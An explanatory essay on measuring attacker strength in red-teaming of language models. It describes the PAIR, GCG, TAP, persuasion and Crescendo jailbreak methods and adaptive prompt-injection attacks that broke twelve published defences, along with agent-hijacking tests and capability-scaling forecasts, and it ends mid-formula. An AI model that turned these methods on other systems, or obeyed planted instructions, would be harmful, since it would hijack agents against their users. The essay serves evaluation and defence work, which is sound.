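# Calibrating attacker strength when one AI model is used to stress-test another

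## Why does a stress test measure the attacker as well as the target?

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it on purpose to find its failures before someone malicious does. People first did this by hand, and many still do, but skilled people are expensive and can only try so many attacks. Developers and researchers therefore often use another AI model as the attacker. It might try to persuade the tested model to give dangerous advice, or plant text in a web page that hijacks the tested model when it reads the page. The result is usually a percentage that depends on both models, and often on a third, rather than on the tested model alone.

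The *attacker* is the model, program or person that tries to cause the failure. The *target* is the model or system under attack. The *judge* is the model, program or person that decides whether an attack worked.

### One attack, from goal to verdict

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces one of the simplest procedures of this kind, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). The researchers give the attacker standing instructions that contain a goal the target ought to refuse, such as writing an email that tricks people out of their passwords, and a broad approach, such as role-play. The attacker writes a prompt, and the target answers it with no memory of earlier prompts. The judge reads both and returns a score of 1 or 0. If the score is 1, the goal counts as achieved and the run ends. If it is 0, the attacker gets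 back its prompt, the target's answer and the score, and writes a new prompt.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations for each goal and stopped each after three rounds, so no goal got more than 90 queries. With Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker and Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, as the target, PAIR achieved 88 of 100 goals.

That 88% is an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved under a stated counting rule. The rule varies between papers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) counts a case as a success if at least one attack works, while *Climbing the Hill* (2026) measures the rate for a single attempt.

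The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 prompts and answers, then compared six automatic judges with the experts' majority vote. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time but flagged 16% of the harmless answers as successes. Llama Guard, the judge they chose, wrongly flagged only 7% but missed 47% of the real successes. Their preference for a judge that undercounts is defensible, but a different judge could have changed every success rate they published.

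PAIR looks for a *jailbreak*, an input by which a user gets a model to give help that its training taught it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. Sometimes the user types it into the chat. In an indirect injection, the text is in a search result or document that the model reads while working. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a user who jailbreaks a model in defiance of its designer from someone who plants an injection, usually to harm the user.

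A *threat model* specifies who the attacker is, its goal, what it may know and change, and what resources it has. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to find prompt injections, and its threat model lets it alter a single tool response (one search result, for example) or a few unprivileged files. GPT-Red typically sees the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will alter, and it gets a limited number of queries to the target. It may not edit the file that holds the user's standing instructions for the agent. Wallace and colleagues enforce these rules with automatic checks that reject illegal attacks, because the attacker could otherwise score by editing things that no real adversary could reach.

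### The main attack methods

A handful of methods turn up again and again in this literature, and they need quite different things from the target.

GCG, for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, is a search over strings. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, append a run of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) to a harmful request, and adjust that run until the target becomes likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Formally, they minimise

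$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}),$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input, suffix included, and $x^{\star}$ is an agreeable opening of $H$ tokens. In each round the gradient of this loss picks out token swaps that look promising; the program tries a batch of them and keeps the best. Computing the gradient takes the target's weights, so GCG cannot run directly against a model behind a commercial interface. Suffixes that Zou and colleagues tuned on small open models did carry over to closed ones, very unevenly: success rates reached 84% against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 2.1% against Claude.

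TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) turns PAIR's single chain of rewrites into a tree. In each round, the attacker writes several variants, an evaluator model discards those it judges unlikely to work before they reach the target, and the best of the rest become starting points for the next round. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, removed branching and pruning in turn. Without branching, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, success stayed within 12% of the full method, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries.

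In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) listed 40 persuasion techniques drawn from social science and trained a model to rephrase any harmful request using a chosen technique. Within ten trials, these persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP) got past Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more than 92% of the time.

Crescendo spreads the attack over a conversation. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), the attacker opens with something innocuous, then builds each message on the target's last reply, moving a little closer to the goal each time. In the *PsychoPass* (2026) version, a judge scores every reply from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.8 counts as success. The attacker has eight turns to reach it and may back up twice to get around a refusal.

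Reinforcement learning changes the attacker itself. The attacker model earns a reward when one of its attacks works, and training shifts its weights towards whatever earned the reward. But *Climbing the Hill* explains that if the target never fails, every attack earns zero and the attacker has nothing to learn from.

### What makes an attacker strong

Chao and colleagues tested the attacker's effect by changing only the attacker model, while keeping the attack method (PAIR), the 100 goals, the budget and the target (Vicuna) the same. Mixtral succeeded on 88% of the goals, Vicuna attacking a copy of itself on 78%, and GPT-3.5 on 69%.

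By Chao and colleagues' count, GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three, so size alone does not explain the order. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target and found that models with more *general ability* make better attackers. But Chao and colleagues suspect that safety training reduced GPT-3.5's *willingness* to attack, and that it also had some trouble formatting its output. Ordinary safety-trained models often refused to rephrase harmful requests for Zeng and colleagues, so they trained their own. Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned all their attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove refusals before measuring anything. Without a step like this, a stress test may not distinguish a capable model that refuses from a weak one.

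*Skill at the task* is a separate factor. When Chao and colleagues deleted the worked examples from the attacker's instructions, success fell from 93% to 76% with the same attacker and target. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), reinforcement learning consistently made one small model, Qwen3-8B, a more effective attacker, though its successful attacks became slightly less varied. Researchers use the term *elicitation* for the prompting, tools and training that bring out a model's full ability. With little elicitation, an attacker's results understate what the underlying model could do.

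The attacker's *access* to the target also matters. Nasr and colleagues distinguish full access to the target's weights and internal states, queries that return its output scores, and queries that return only text. The level of access determines which methods can run. Chao and colleagues could try GCG on only two of their seven targets because the other five were closed.

An attacker's *knowledge of the defence* is easy to overlook. A *static attack set* is a fixed list of attack texts that somebody wrote before knowing the target or its defence. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker revises its attempts in response to the target's behaviour or the defence's design. Chao and colleagues collected prompts that worked on an undefended Vicuna, then replayed them with SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly perturbs the input. Success dropped from 88% to 39%. SmoothLLM may be a useful defence, but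 the prompts were written without knowledge of it, so this test doesn't show how well it would resist an adaptive attack.

Feedback affects an attacker's success even when the number of queries stays the same. Wallace and colleagues had one frozen attacker model use the same number of queries either on independent attempts or on successive attempts in which it could see the earlier results. The successive attempts succeeded more often, and the advantage was clearest when the attacker had many queries.

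The last ingredient is the *attempt budget*, which is the number of tries or queries, or the amount of computation, the attacker gets per goal. A large budget does not make up for a poor method. In Chao and colleagues' comparison on Vicuna, GCG used about 256,000 queries per goal and achieved 56% of the goals, while PAIR achieved 88% with at most 90 queries per goal. Extra budget does not always help, either. When they let PAIR's conversations run past 50 rounds, performance dropped because the attacker got stuck in a loop.

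Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should not limit the attacker's computation, since a defence that a GPU cluster can break within 24 hours is not really secure. That seems right for deciding whether a defence works. A developer who wants to know what a casual user could manage in an evening also has reason to test an attacker with little computation, as long as they report the limit next to the result.

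### What a failed attack proves

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) noted in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, whereas the defender has to show that no attack will work.

One can write this down. Let $V$ be the share of goals that at least one attack within the threat model could achieve against a given target. Nobody can observe $V$ directly. Any particular attacker finds some of the working attacks and misses others, so

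$$\text{ASR}(\text{attacker}, \text{target}) \le V(\text{target}).$$

A high success rate therefore shows that $V$ is at least that high, but after a low one, $V$ could still be anywhere between the measured rate and 100%. The lower bound holds only if the judge is right and the attack stays within the threat model. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand to make sure that none exploited a weakness in the scoring.

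A stress test with a weak attacker can get the order of the targets wrong, as well as the level. An invented case with two targets, two attackers and 100 goals illustrates this.

| | Goals achieved against target A | Goals achieved against target B | Target that looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker X | 10 | 20 | A |
| Attacker Y | 60 | 30 | B |
| X and Y pooled | 60 to 70 | 30 to 50 | B |

Suppose X relies on role-play and Y on long conversations, and A's developer trained hard against role-play and did little about conversations. A developer who ran only X would publish a true figure, 10%, and buyers would pick the wrong model. (Wrong, that is, if anybody like Y is out there.)

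The order of the targets flips when Y replaces X because success depends on how the particular attacker and target match up, as well as on the attacker's strength and the target's toughness. If only the gap between strength and toughness mattered, switching to Y would raise both rates and keep the order the same. Because the match matters too, no single conversion factor can turn X's results into Y's.

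Pooling the attackers' results helps. If a goal counts as achieved when either attacker achieved it, the total against A is at least 60, if Y achieved everything that X did, and at most 70, if the two never overlapped. The total against B is between 30 and 50. B therefore does better than A whatever the overlap, though a third attacker could still reverse the order again.

### The precedent of image classifiers

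Researchers who work on image classifiers faced this problem before chatbots were common. An *adversarial example* is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. The standard way to find one is to follow the gradient of the classifier's error. Many researchers proposed defences and tested them with gradient attacks that failed.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine such defences from a single 2018 conference. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient that attacks follow, sometimes without their designers intending it, so the attacks failed and the classifier looked robust. Athalye and colleagues then used attacks that worked around the spoiled gradient, and broke six of the seven completely and one in part.

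Thermometer encoding is a defense that recodes each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training (training the classifier on attacked images) and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this result with the designers' attack, but their own stronger attack reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier less accurate under attack, although the designers' weaker attack had made it look like a 30-point gain.

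They also listed signs that the attack itself is flawed: random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed, an attacker without access to the weights outperforms one with access, or an attacker allowed to change the image without limit still succeeds less than 100% of the time. Checks like these cannot prove that a target is robust, but they can reveal when a failed attack is not evidence of robustness.

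By 2020 nearly every evaluation of a new defence included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen recent defences they tested, using only known tools. Defence designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need tuning to each defence.

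Croce and Hein (2020) took the opposite approach in the same year, automating what they could in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their AutoAttack suite runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are gradient attacks that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and one searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds, the same pooling as in the invented example. They tested 49 defended classifiers without random components. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one of them, and more than ten points lower for 13.

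In their results, the ranking of two defences reversed depending on the attack. Under one of the gradient attacks alone, a defence by Zhang and Xu kept 71% accuracy and one by Carmon and colleagues kept 62%. Under the full suite of attacks, Zhang and Xu's defence kept 36% and Carmon and colleagues' kept 60%.

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. This is compatible with what Tramèr and colleagues found, since a fixed suite gives everyone the same minimum test, and someone who studies a particular defence may find a stronger attack. RobustBench, the field's leaderboard, can record both kinds of result. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known accuracy estimate from any evaluation.

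*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) relays complaints that the suite alters images enough for a detector to notice, and that its results depend on image resolution. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the leaderboard's standard tool. A common test did not solve the underlying problem, however. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no defence yet that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

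Strong attacks have been harder to automate against language models than against image classifiers, where a program that needs little compute beats any human attacker. In a 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve language-model defences and observed that automated attacks were slow, needed a lot of compute and were routinely worse than expert people. They judged the testing of such defences to be in a worse state than image-classifier research had been a decade earlier. GPT-Red has since found more working attacks than human red-teamers did on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest.

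## What happens when a defence is tested only against weak attackers?

People who design a defence for a language model usually test it themselves. Until late 2025, many of them either replayed a static attack set or ran a stock method such as GCG on a small budget, without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues took twelve well-known defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each again with more effort. All twelve failed, and the attackers achieved more than 90% of their goals against most of them.

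### One loop, four kinds of attacker

The attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by trying them on the defended system, and uses the promising ones to improve its next proposals. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways.

The researchers considered gradient search unreliable on text and used it against only one defence. In the reinforcement-learning version of the attack, the attacker, a model without safety training, got five tries per session and saw the target's answer and a score after each try. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each case and trained the attacker on the scores.

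The third version is an evolutionary search. A program keeps a pool of earlier attempts and repeatedly prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro to write better ones. A second model grades every attempt from 1 to 10, because a pass or fail result would not show which failed attempts came closer to succeeding, and the search would be reduced to random guessing. The search gets at most 800 queries per case.

The fourth attacker was a group of more than 500 people who entered an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the target's reasoning and actions as it read their text. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, so people kept working on a challenge after they had beaten it.

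For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. They tested eight of the twelve defences against the search and the crowd on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and a calendar to do a user's task and encounters text planted to make it do something else.

The defences fall into four types. Prompting defences put reminders or markings around untrusted text, and training defences teach the model to resist known attacks. Detectors are separate classifiers that screen the model's inputs or outputs. Secret-knowledge defences run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

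| Type | Defence | Success of weaker attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | – | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | – | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | – | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Detector | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Detector | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
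| Detector | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Detector | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | near 0% | 100% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 23% | 95% |

The weaker-attack figures for MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel come from their designers, and the rest come from AgentDojo's static attacks. A dash means the researchers tested that defence only with their own optimising attacks. The detector rows are for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the detector added, and the MELON row is for Llama 3.3 70B.

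Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because they followed each defence's own test procedure and the procedures differ. The results also depend a good deal on the model behind the defence. The 1% for Spotlighting is a best case, because AgentDojo's static attack succeeded 28% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures above 95% do not hold for every model either, since with GPT-5 Mini the search reached 47% against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching.

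### What the weaker tests had missed

The results for GPT-5 Mini are the clearest example of the trouble with a static attack set. Nasr and colleagues tested the model on AgentDojo without any defence and with seven different ones. The static attack scored 0% in all eight cases, while the search scored between 47% and 81%. A designer who added a defence to GPT-5 Mini and ran only the static attack would have reported a perfect result, even though the undefended model did just as well.

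MetaSecAlign allows a cleaner comparison because it is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections. That training cut the static attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the search's success rate only fell from 100% to 96%. The median successful search needed 37 queries instead of 14, so the training did help, though much less than the static result suggests.

An attack can also be weak for small technical reasons. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a study of another jailbreak defence, reports that Schwinn and Geisler made only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation of Circuit Breakers and reached 100% success on both released models. The designers had used the right kind of attack but set it up badly. Schwinn and Geisler's attack alters the numbers the model uses to represent its input, so it needs the model's weights, but Nasr and colleagues also reached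 100% with ordinary text.

MELON lets researchers separate the effect of knowing the defence from the effect of trying repeatedly. It first runs the model normally and records every tool call. It then runs the model again, replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the model repeats a call from the first run, the user's request can't be the reason, so MELON attributes the call to planted text.

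On Llama 3.3 70B, the static attack succeeded against MELON 23% of the time. The search had no information about the defence but still reached 76%, because it found by chance texts that worked only in the normal run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker the MELON paper and its implementation, it soon learned to write injections that had no effect during a summary, and success rose to 95%.

Searching with feedback therefore added 53 points here, and knowing the design added another 19, so keeping MELON's design private would not have been enough to protect it. This result covers one defence on one model, and a defence that relies more on secrecy might show a different split.

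### The search against the crowd

The search and the contestants both attempted 29 of the AgentDojo scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one contestant succeeded in each. The claim that people still beat automated attackers comes from this result, but Nasr and colleagues note that as many as 500 people worked on a scenario, whereas the search got a single run with no restarts. They expect that several runs would have done better, because the search's results vary a lot between runs.

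Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and the search beat the other two. So one run of the search was about as good as a strong individual, and much of the crowd's advantage probably came from its size and variety.

Most of the crowd's attempts were poor. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions worked on each of the six models, and on one model none did. A developer who hired a few contestants at random for an afternoon could easily have concluded that MELON was almost impossible to break.

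### The US government's agent-hijacking tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, had measured the same gap nine months earlier. It tested an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, reports that the strongest of those attacks hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for this model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time.

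The team developed the attacks on a random subset of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on the rest, so the 81% does not come from tailoring an attack to one test case. The attacks also worked in the three other simulated environments, though the team had not written them for those.

The upgraded Sonnet resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor did. A developer who compared the two versions only on those attacks would have seen real progress, but no sign that a few people with a new idea could undo most of it.

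CAISI also tested repeated attempts. A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. Across five malicious tasks, such as running a harmful script or sending out a login code, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

That increase is smaller than it might look. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of working, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be

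$$(1-0.57)^{25} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10},$$

and the success rate after 25 attempts would be practically 100%. It stopped at 80% because the odds differ widely between cases, and in some of them this attack hardly ever works. Repeating an attack exploits the target's randomness, but a target that reliably resists one text calls for a different text.

### Is an attacker with unlimited computation realistic?

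Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computation. The obvious objection is that most real attackers don't have that much, or wouldn't use it for something as minor as hijacking a person's calendar.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, develop this objection into a method of measurement. They accept that static tests overstate robustness, but they think the underlying mistake is treating all queries as requiring equal effort. Classical security rates a system by its *work factor*, the effort an adversary needs to break it. An ordinary success rate omits this effort. If one model complies with a harmful request at once and another on the tenth attempt, a test with ten attempts scores both at 100%.

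They propose to report how much computation an attack needs before it achieves a given share of its goals:

$$\text{cost to break} = K(q^{*}), \qquad q^{*} = \text{the smallest } q \text{ for which } S(q) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here $q$ is the number of queries the attacker may use per goal, $S(q)$ is the share of goals it achieves within $q$ queries, and $K(q)$ is the average computation it uses per goal. A tester could set a threshold other than one half.

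With ten queries against Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, GCG achieved 73% of the goals and a set of ready-made jailbreak templates achieved 94%. To reach a 50% success rate, GCG needed about 400 trillion arithmetic operations per goal and the templates needed about 23 trillion, so an attacker with limited compute would use the templates.

A drawback of the measure is that it includes the computation used to run the target, which someone attacking through a chat window doesn't have to supply. A bigger target therefore looks harder to break even if it takes the same number of tries. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG needed 20 times as much computation against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen as against the half-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so most of that factor could come from its size alone.

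Nasr and colleagues answer the objection in advance, writing that they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers conventionally assume that the adversary knows the system and has ample computing power, so that the test measures the strength of the defence rather than the limits of the attacker. Nasr and colleagues' rule that a defence must withstand a day of attack on a GPU cluster still allows defences that rely on attacks needing too much computation. Good encryption qualifies because breaking it takes more computation than anyone has.

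Their results answer it better than the principle does, because their search needed few queries. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the median number of queries ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence, and it mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200. These medians make the search look somewhat more efficient than it was, because they leave out the scenarios where it failed, but even a casual attacker could make a hundred queries.

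Their attackers could see the detectors' confidence scores, which a real service might not reveal, and could send dozens of suspicious messages without having an account blocked. These advantages seem to me a better target for the objection than the computation.

The compute cost of an attack can be a misleading measure of its difficulty. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes an automated attack on an Anthropic safeguard that had been fully broken only once in more than 3,700 hours of human attack. The automated attack used about 660,000 queries and cost about $330, but that cost excludes months of development. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with UK AISI's help. The attack also broke an OpenAI safeguard, but UK AISI notes that it used accounts exempt from bans, and that an ordinary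 account would probably have lost access after so many flagged messages.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) concludes that a well-resourced adversary can still evade Anthropic's later safeguards. But a casual attacker is unlikely to succeed. Testers would do well to let the attacker use as many resources as it needs, and to publish how many queries and how much money and expert time it used. The dispute about realistic budgets hardly matters if a defence fails after 14 queries, but if it fails after 660,000, the effort required is the most useful part of the result.

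### Later tests, and what has survived them

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* and found the same gap, though often a smaller one. They tested seven defences and took the most successful attack on each. On one small open model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on another it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Even these gaps may be too large, because they ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they had picked from the vulnerable ones to save money.

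An adaptive attack can still be weak. *PISmith* (2026) reports that TAP and PAIR, which revise their attempts after each failure, averaged success rates of only 11% and 16% against a smaller version of MetaSecAlign. RL-Hammer, which learns by reinforcement learning, reached 48% on a single attempt, and PISmith's own trained attacker did substantially better. A method can also be weaker when somebody else runs it. *Learning to Inject* (2026) used the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues as a baseline in a different set-up, and the search succeeded only 40% and 35% of the time.

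This makes low attack success rates on newer models hard to interpret. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) that TAP hijacked a small open model in 45% of attempts and GPT-5 in about 5%. GPT-5 is surely the tougher target, but we can't tell from the 5% how much tougher it would be against a better attacker.

*RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence based on further training, handles this problem well. Its developers tested the defence with the PISmith attacker, but in most configurations the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They wrote that a failed optimisation run is not evidence of robustness, and they left the zero success rate out of their claims.

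Some defences have done well in adaptive tests. He et al. trained a model to check, before each action, whether the action follows from the user's own request. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded against it less than 10% of the time. The same team built the defence and chose the attacks, so a test by an outside team would be stronger evidence.

The more promising defences that remain don't rely on the model's judgement. Nasr and colleagues chose not to test one such group, which includes CaMeL. These defences fix the plan of action before the model reads any untrusted text, so planted text can't change the plan. The attack was therefore bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These defences also suit only a limited range of tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. The twelve broken defences therefore don't cover every kind of defence.

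In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out that designers had tested out-of-band defences mostly on static attacks, as the designers of the broken defences had. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules outside the model. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while their adaptive attack succeeded against Progent 2.6% of the time.

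An attacker who knows more should never do worse, because the old attack is still available. The drop from 4.2% to 2.6% therefore reflects something about the attack. Narisetty and colleagues think that disguising the malicious request as routine business made it less forceful, so the model ignored it more often. They used one handwritten template against one weak model, and they acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

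*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a stronger attacker, which evolved its strategies over hundreds of rounds as it tried to extract secrets from nine defended configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checks each answer before the user sees it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This result is strong but applies to a narrow task, because developers must specify in advance what such a filter should block.

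*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a structural defence with a mathematical guarantee about which actions untrusted text can authorise. Its adaptive attackers, one of which had inside knowledge of the design, tried 12 times to authorise an action and always failed. If those attempts were independent, the result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence. The case for the defence therefore has to rest on the guarantee, which is only as reliable as its assumptions about the system around the model.

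Developers have begun to describe their attackers more fully. *AttriGuard* (2026), for example, specifies that its attacker receives a description of the defence, sees which actions the defence blocked, and gets 200 evaluations per case. Nasr and colleagues' search stopped improving at about 200 evaluations, although a stronger attacker might make better use of the same number.

Google DeepMind's latest tests suggest that a defence tested only against weak attackers would appear strong. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that early static attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and that recent Gemini models resist more than 99% of the attacks carried over from a large public contest. The researchers then built an attacker from 16 cooperating agents, which share notes and see one another's best attempts.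 The attacker tried to trigger harmless but irrelevant tool calls, and the researchers switched off the protections outside the model, so the results measure how readily the model obeys planted text, not the harm that a deployed product would suffer.

When three older Gemini models took turns running the attacking agents, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within the first 150 queries. When Argon itself ran the agents, its resistance fell to 87% at the same number of queries and to 66% at the full budget of 320.

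## Can an attacker's success be predicted from its general ability?

Gemini 4 Argon was less resistant to Google DeepMind's swarm of attacking agents when the agents ran on Argon itself than when they ran on older models. If stronger models attack better by a predictable amount, a tester could use the attacker's and target's benchmark scores to tell beforehand whether a failed attack would be meaningful evidence that the target is robust.

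Panfilov and colleagues looked for a rule that predicts an attacker's success at jailbreaking from its general ability. The first version of their paper, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs. The February 2026 revision covers more than 600 and replaces "Laws" in the title with "Trends". "Trends" is the better word because the rule fits most targets but is weakest where a forecaster would most want to use it.

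### 22 attackers against 29 targets

The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style multiple-choice questions in subjects including physics, law and psychology. A score of 0.62 means the model got 62% of the questions right. The researchers had 22 attackers, which they had trained not to refuse, and 29 targets, giving 638 possible pairs.

The goals were 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection that researchers use to compare jailbreaks. The attacker had up to 25 tries at each request. It used one of four methods, including PAIR and Crescendo, in which a model writes plain language much as a human red-teamer would. One judge scored each try so that the attacker could improve on it. A separate judge, which had no part in the attack, decided which goals were achieved. An attacker that keeps revising until a judge approves will sometimes fool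 the judge instead of the target, and a second judge should catch some of those cases.

A single pair is weak evidence because, with 50 goals, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, if the goals are treated as a random sample. The number of pairs also overstates the evidence about attackers. The study has only 22 attackers, and models from one family share much of their training, so it has at most 22 independent points along the scale of attacker ability.

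Still, the overall pattern was strong. More capable models were better attackers, and success against a target fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's.

### The formula

A straight line through the raw scores would eventually predict success rates above 100%. To avoid this, Panfilov and colleagues put every percentage on the logit scale, which stretches from minus infinity to plus infinity. The *capability gap* between an attacker with score $a$ and a target with score $t$ is

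$$\delta = \text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(t), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and the model for the success rate is

$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\,\delta + b.$$

The slope $k$ determines how quickly the success rate rises as the attacker's ability advantage $\delta$ grows. The intercept $b$ sets the success rate when the two models are equally able ($\delta = 0$).

The formula is easier to picture in odds. A model that scores 0.80 gets four questions right for each one it gets wrong, so its odds are 4. Taking exponentials of both sides gives

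$$\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = e^{b}\left(\frac{a/(1-a)}{t/(1-t)}\right)^{k}.$$

The paper's median value of $k$ is 1.73, so if an attacker's odds on the benchmark double, its odds of breaking a typical target rise by a factor of $2^{1.73}$, or about 3.3.

To forecast how well people will do as attackers, the researchers assign a human red-teamer an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. If this person attacks a model that scores 0.62, the two logits are 2.18 and 0.49, a gap of 1.69. With the paper's median $b$ of −0.79, the right-hand side is 2.13, which corresponds to a predicted success rate of 89%. The predicted rate is 31% against a target that also scores 0.898 and 11% against one that scores 0.95.

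These three percentages are probably too low, because the paper seems to have a sign error. Its appendix writes the model as above, with $b$ added, and gives the median $b$ as −0.79. But in its table of individual fits, $b$ is positive for 19 of 23 targets, excluding outliers, and the median of those 23 values is +1.23. The two medians also differ in size, so they may not cover the same targets, but +0.79 seems more likely than −0.79.

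The abstract also suggests that $b$ is +0.79 rather than −0.79. According to the abstract, success "drops sharply once the target's capability exceeds the attacker's". A curve of this shape is steepest where it crosses 50%, at $\delta = -b/k$. If $b$ is +0.79, the steepest drop is at a gap of −0.46, where the target is slightly ahead, which matches the abstract. If $b$ is −0.79, the steepest drop is at +0.46, where the attacker is still ahead.

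| Target's score | Gap for an attacker at 0.898 | Success rate with b = −0.79 | Success rate with b = +0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 1.69 | 89% | 98% |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% | 37% |

The sign doesn't affect the claim that success falls as the target becomes more capable relative to the attacker, because that depends on the slope. But the sign matters a lot to anyone using the forecast. A developer who expects expert red-teamers to succeed against the next model one time in ten would plan quite differently from one who expects them to succeed more than a third of the time. The calculations below use +0.79.

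### What one target's curve leaves open

The formula has the abilities of both models in it, which makes it look as if the data had confirmed the role of each. The evidence for the attacker's ability is the more direct of the two. Panfilov and colleagues fit $k$ and $b$ to each target separately, and within one such fit the target's score is a constant. The formula can then be rearranged as

$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\,\text{logit}(a) + \big(b - k\,\text{logit}(t)\big).$$

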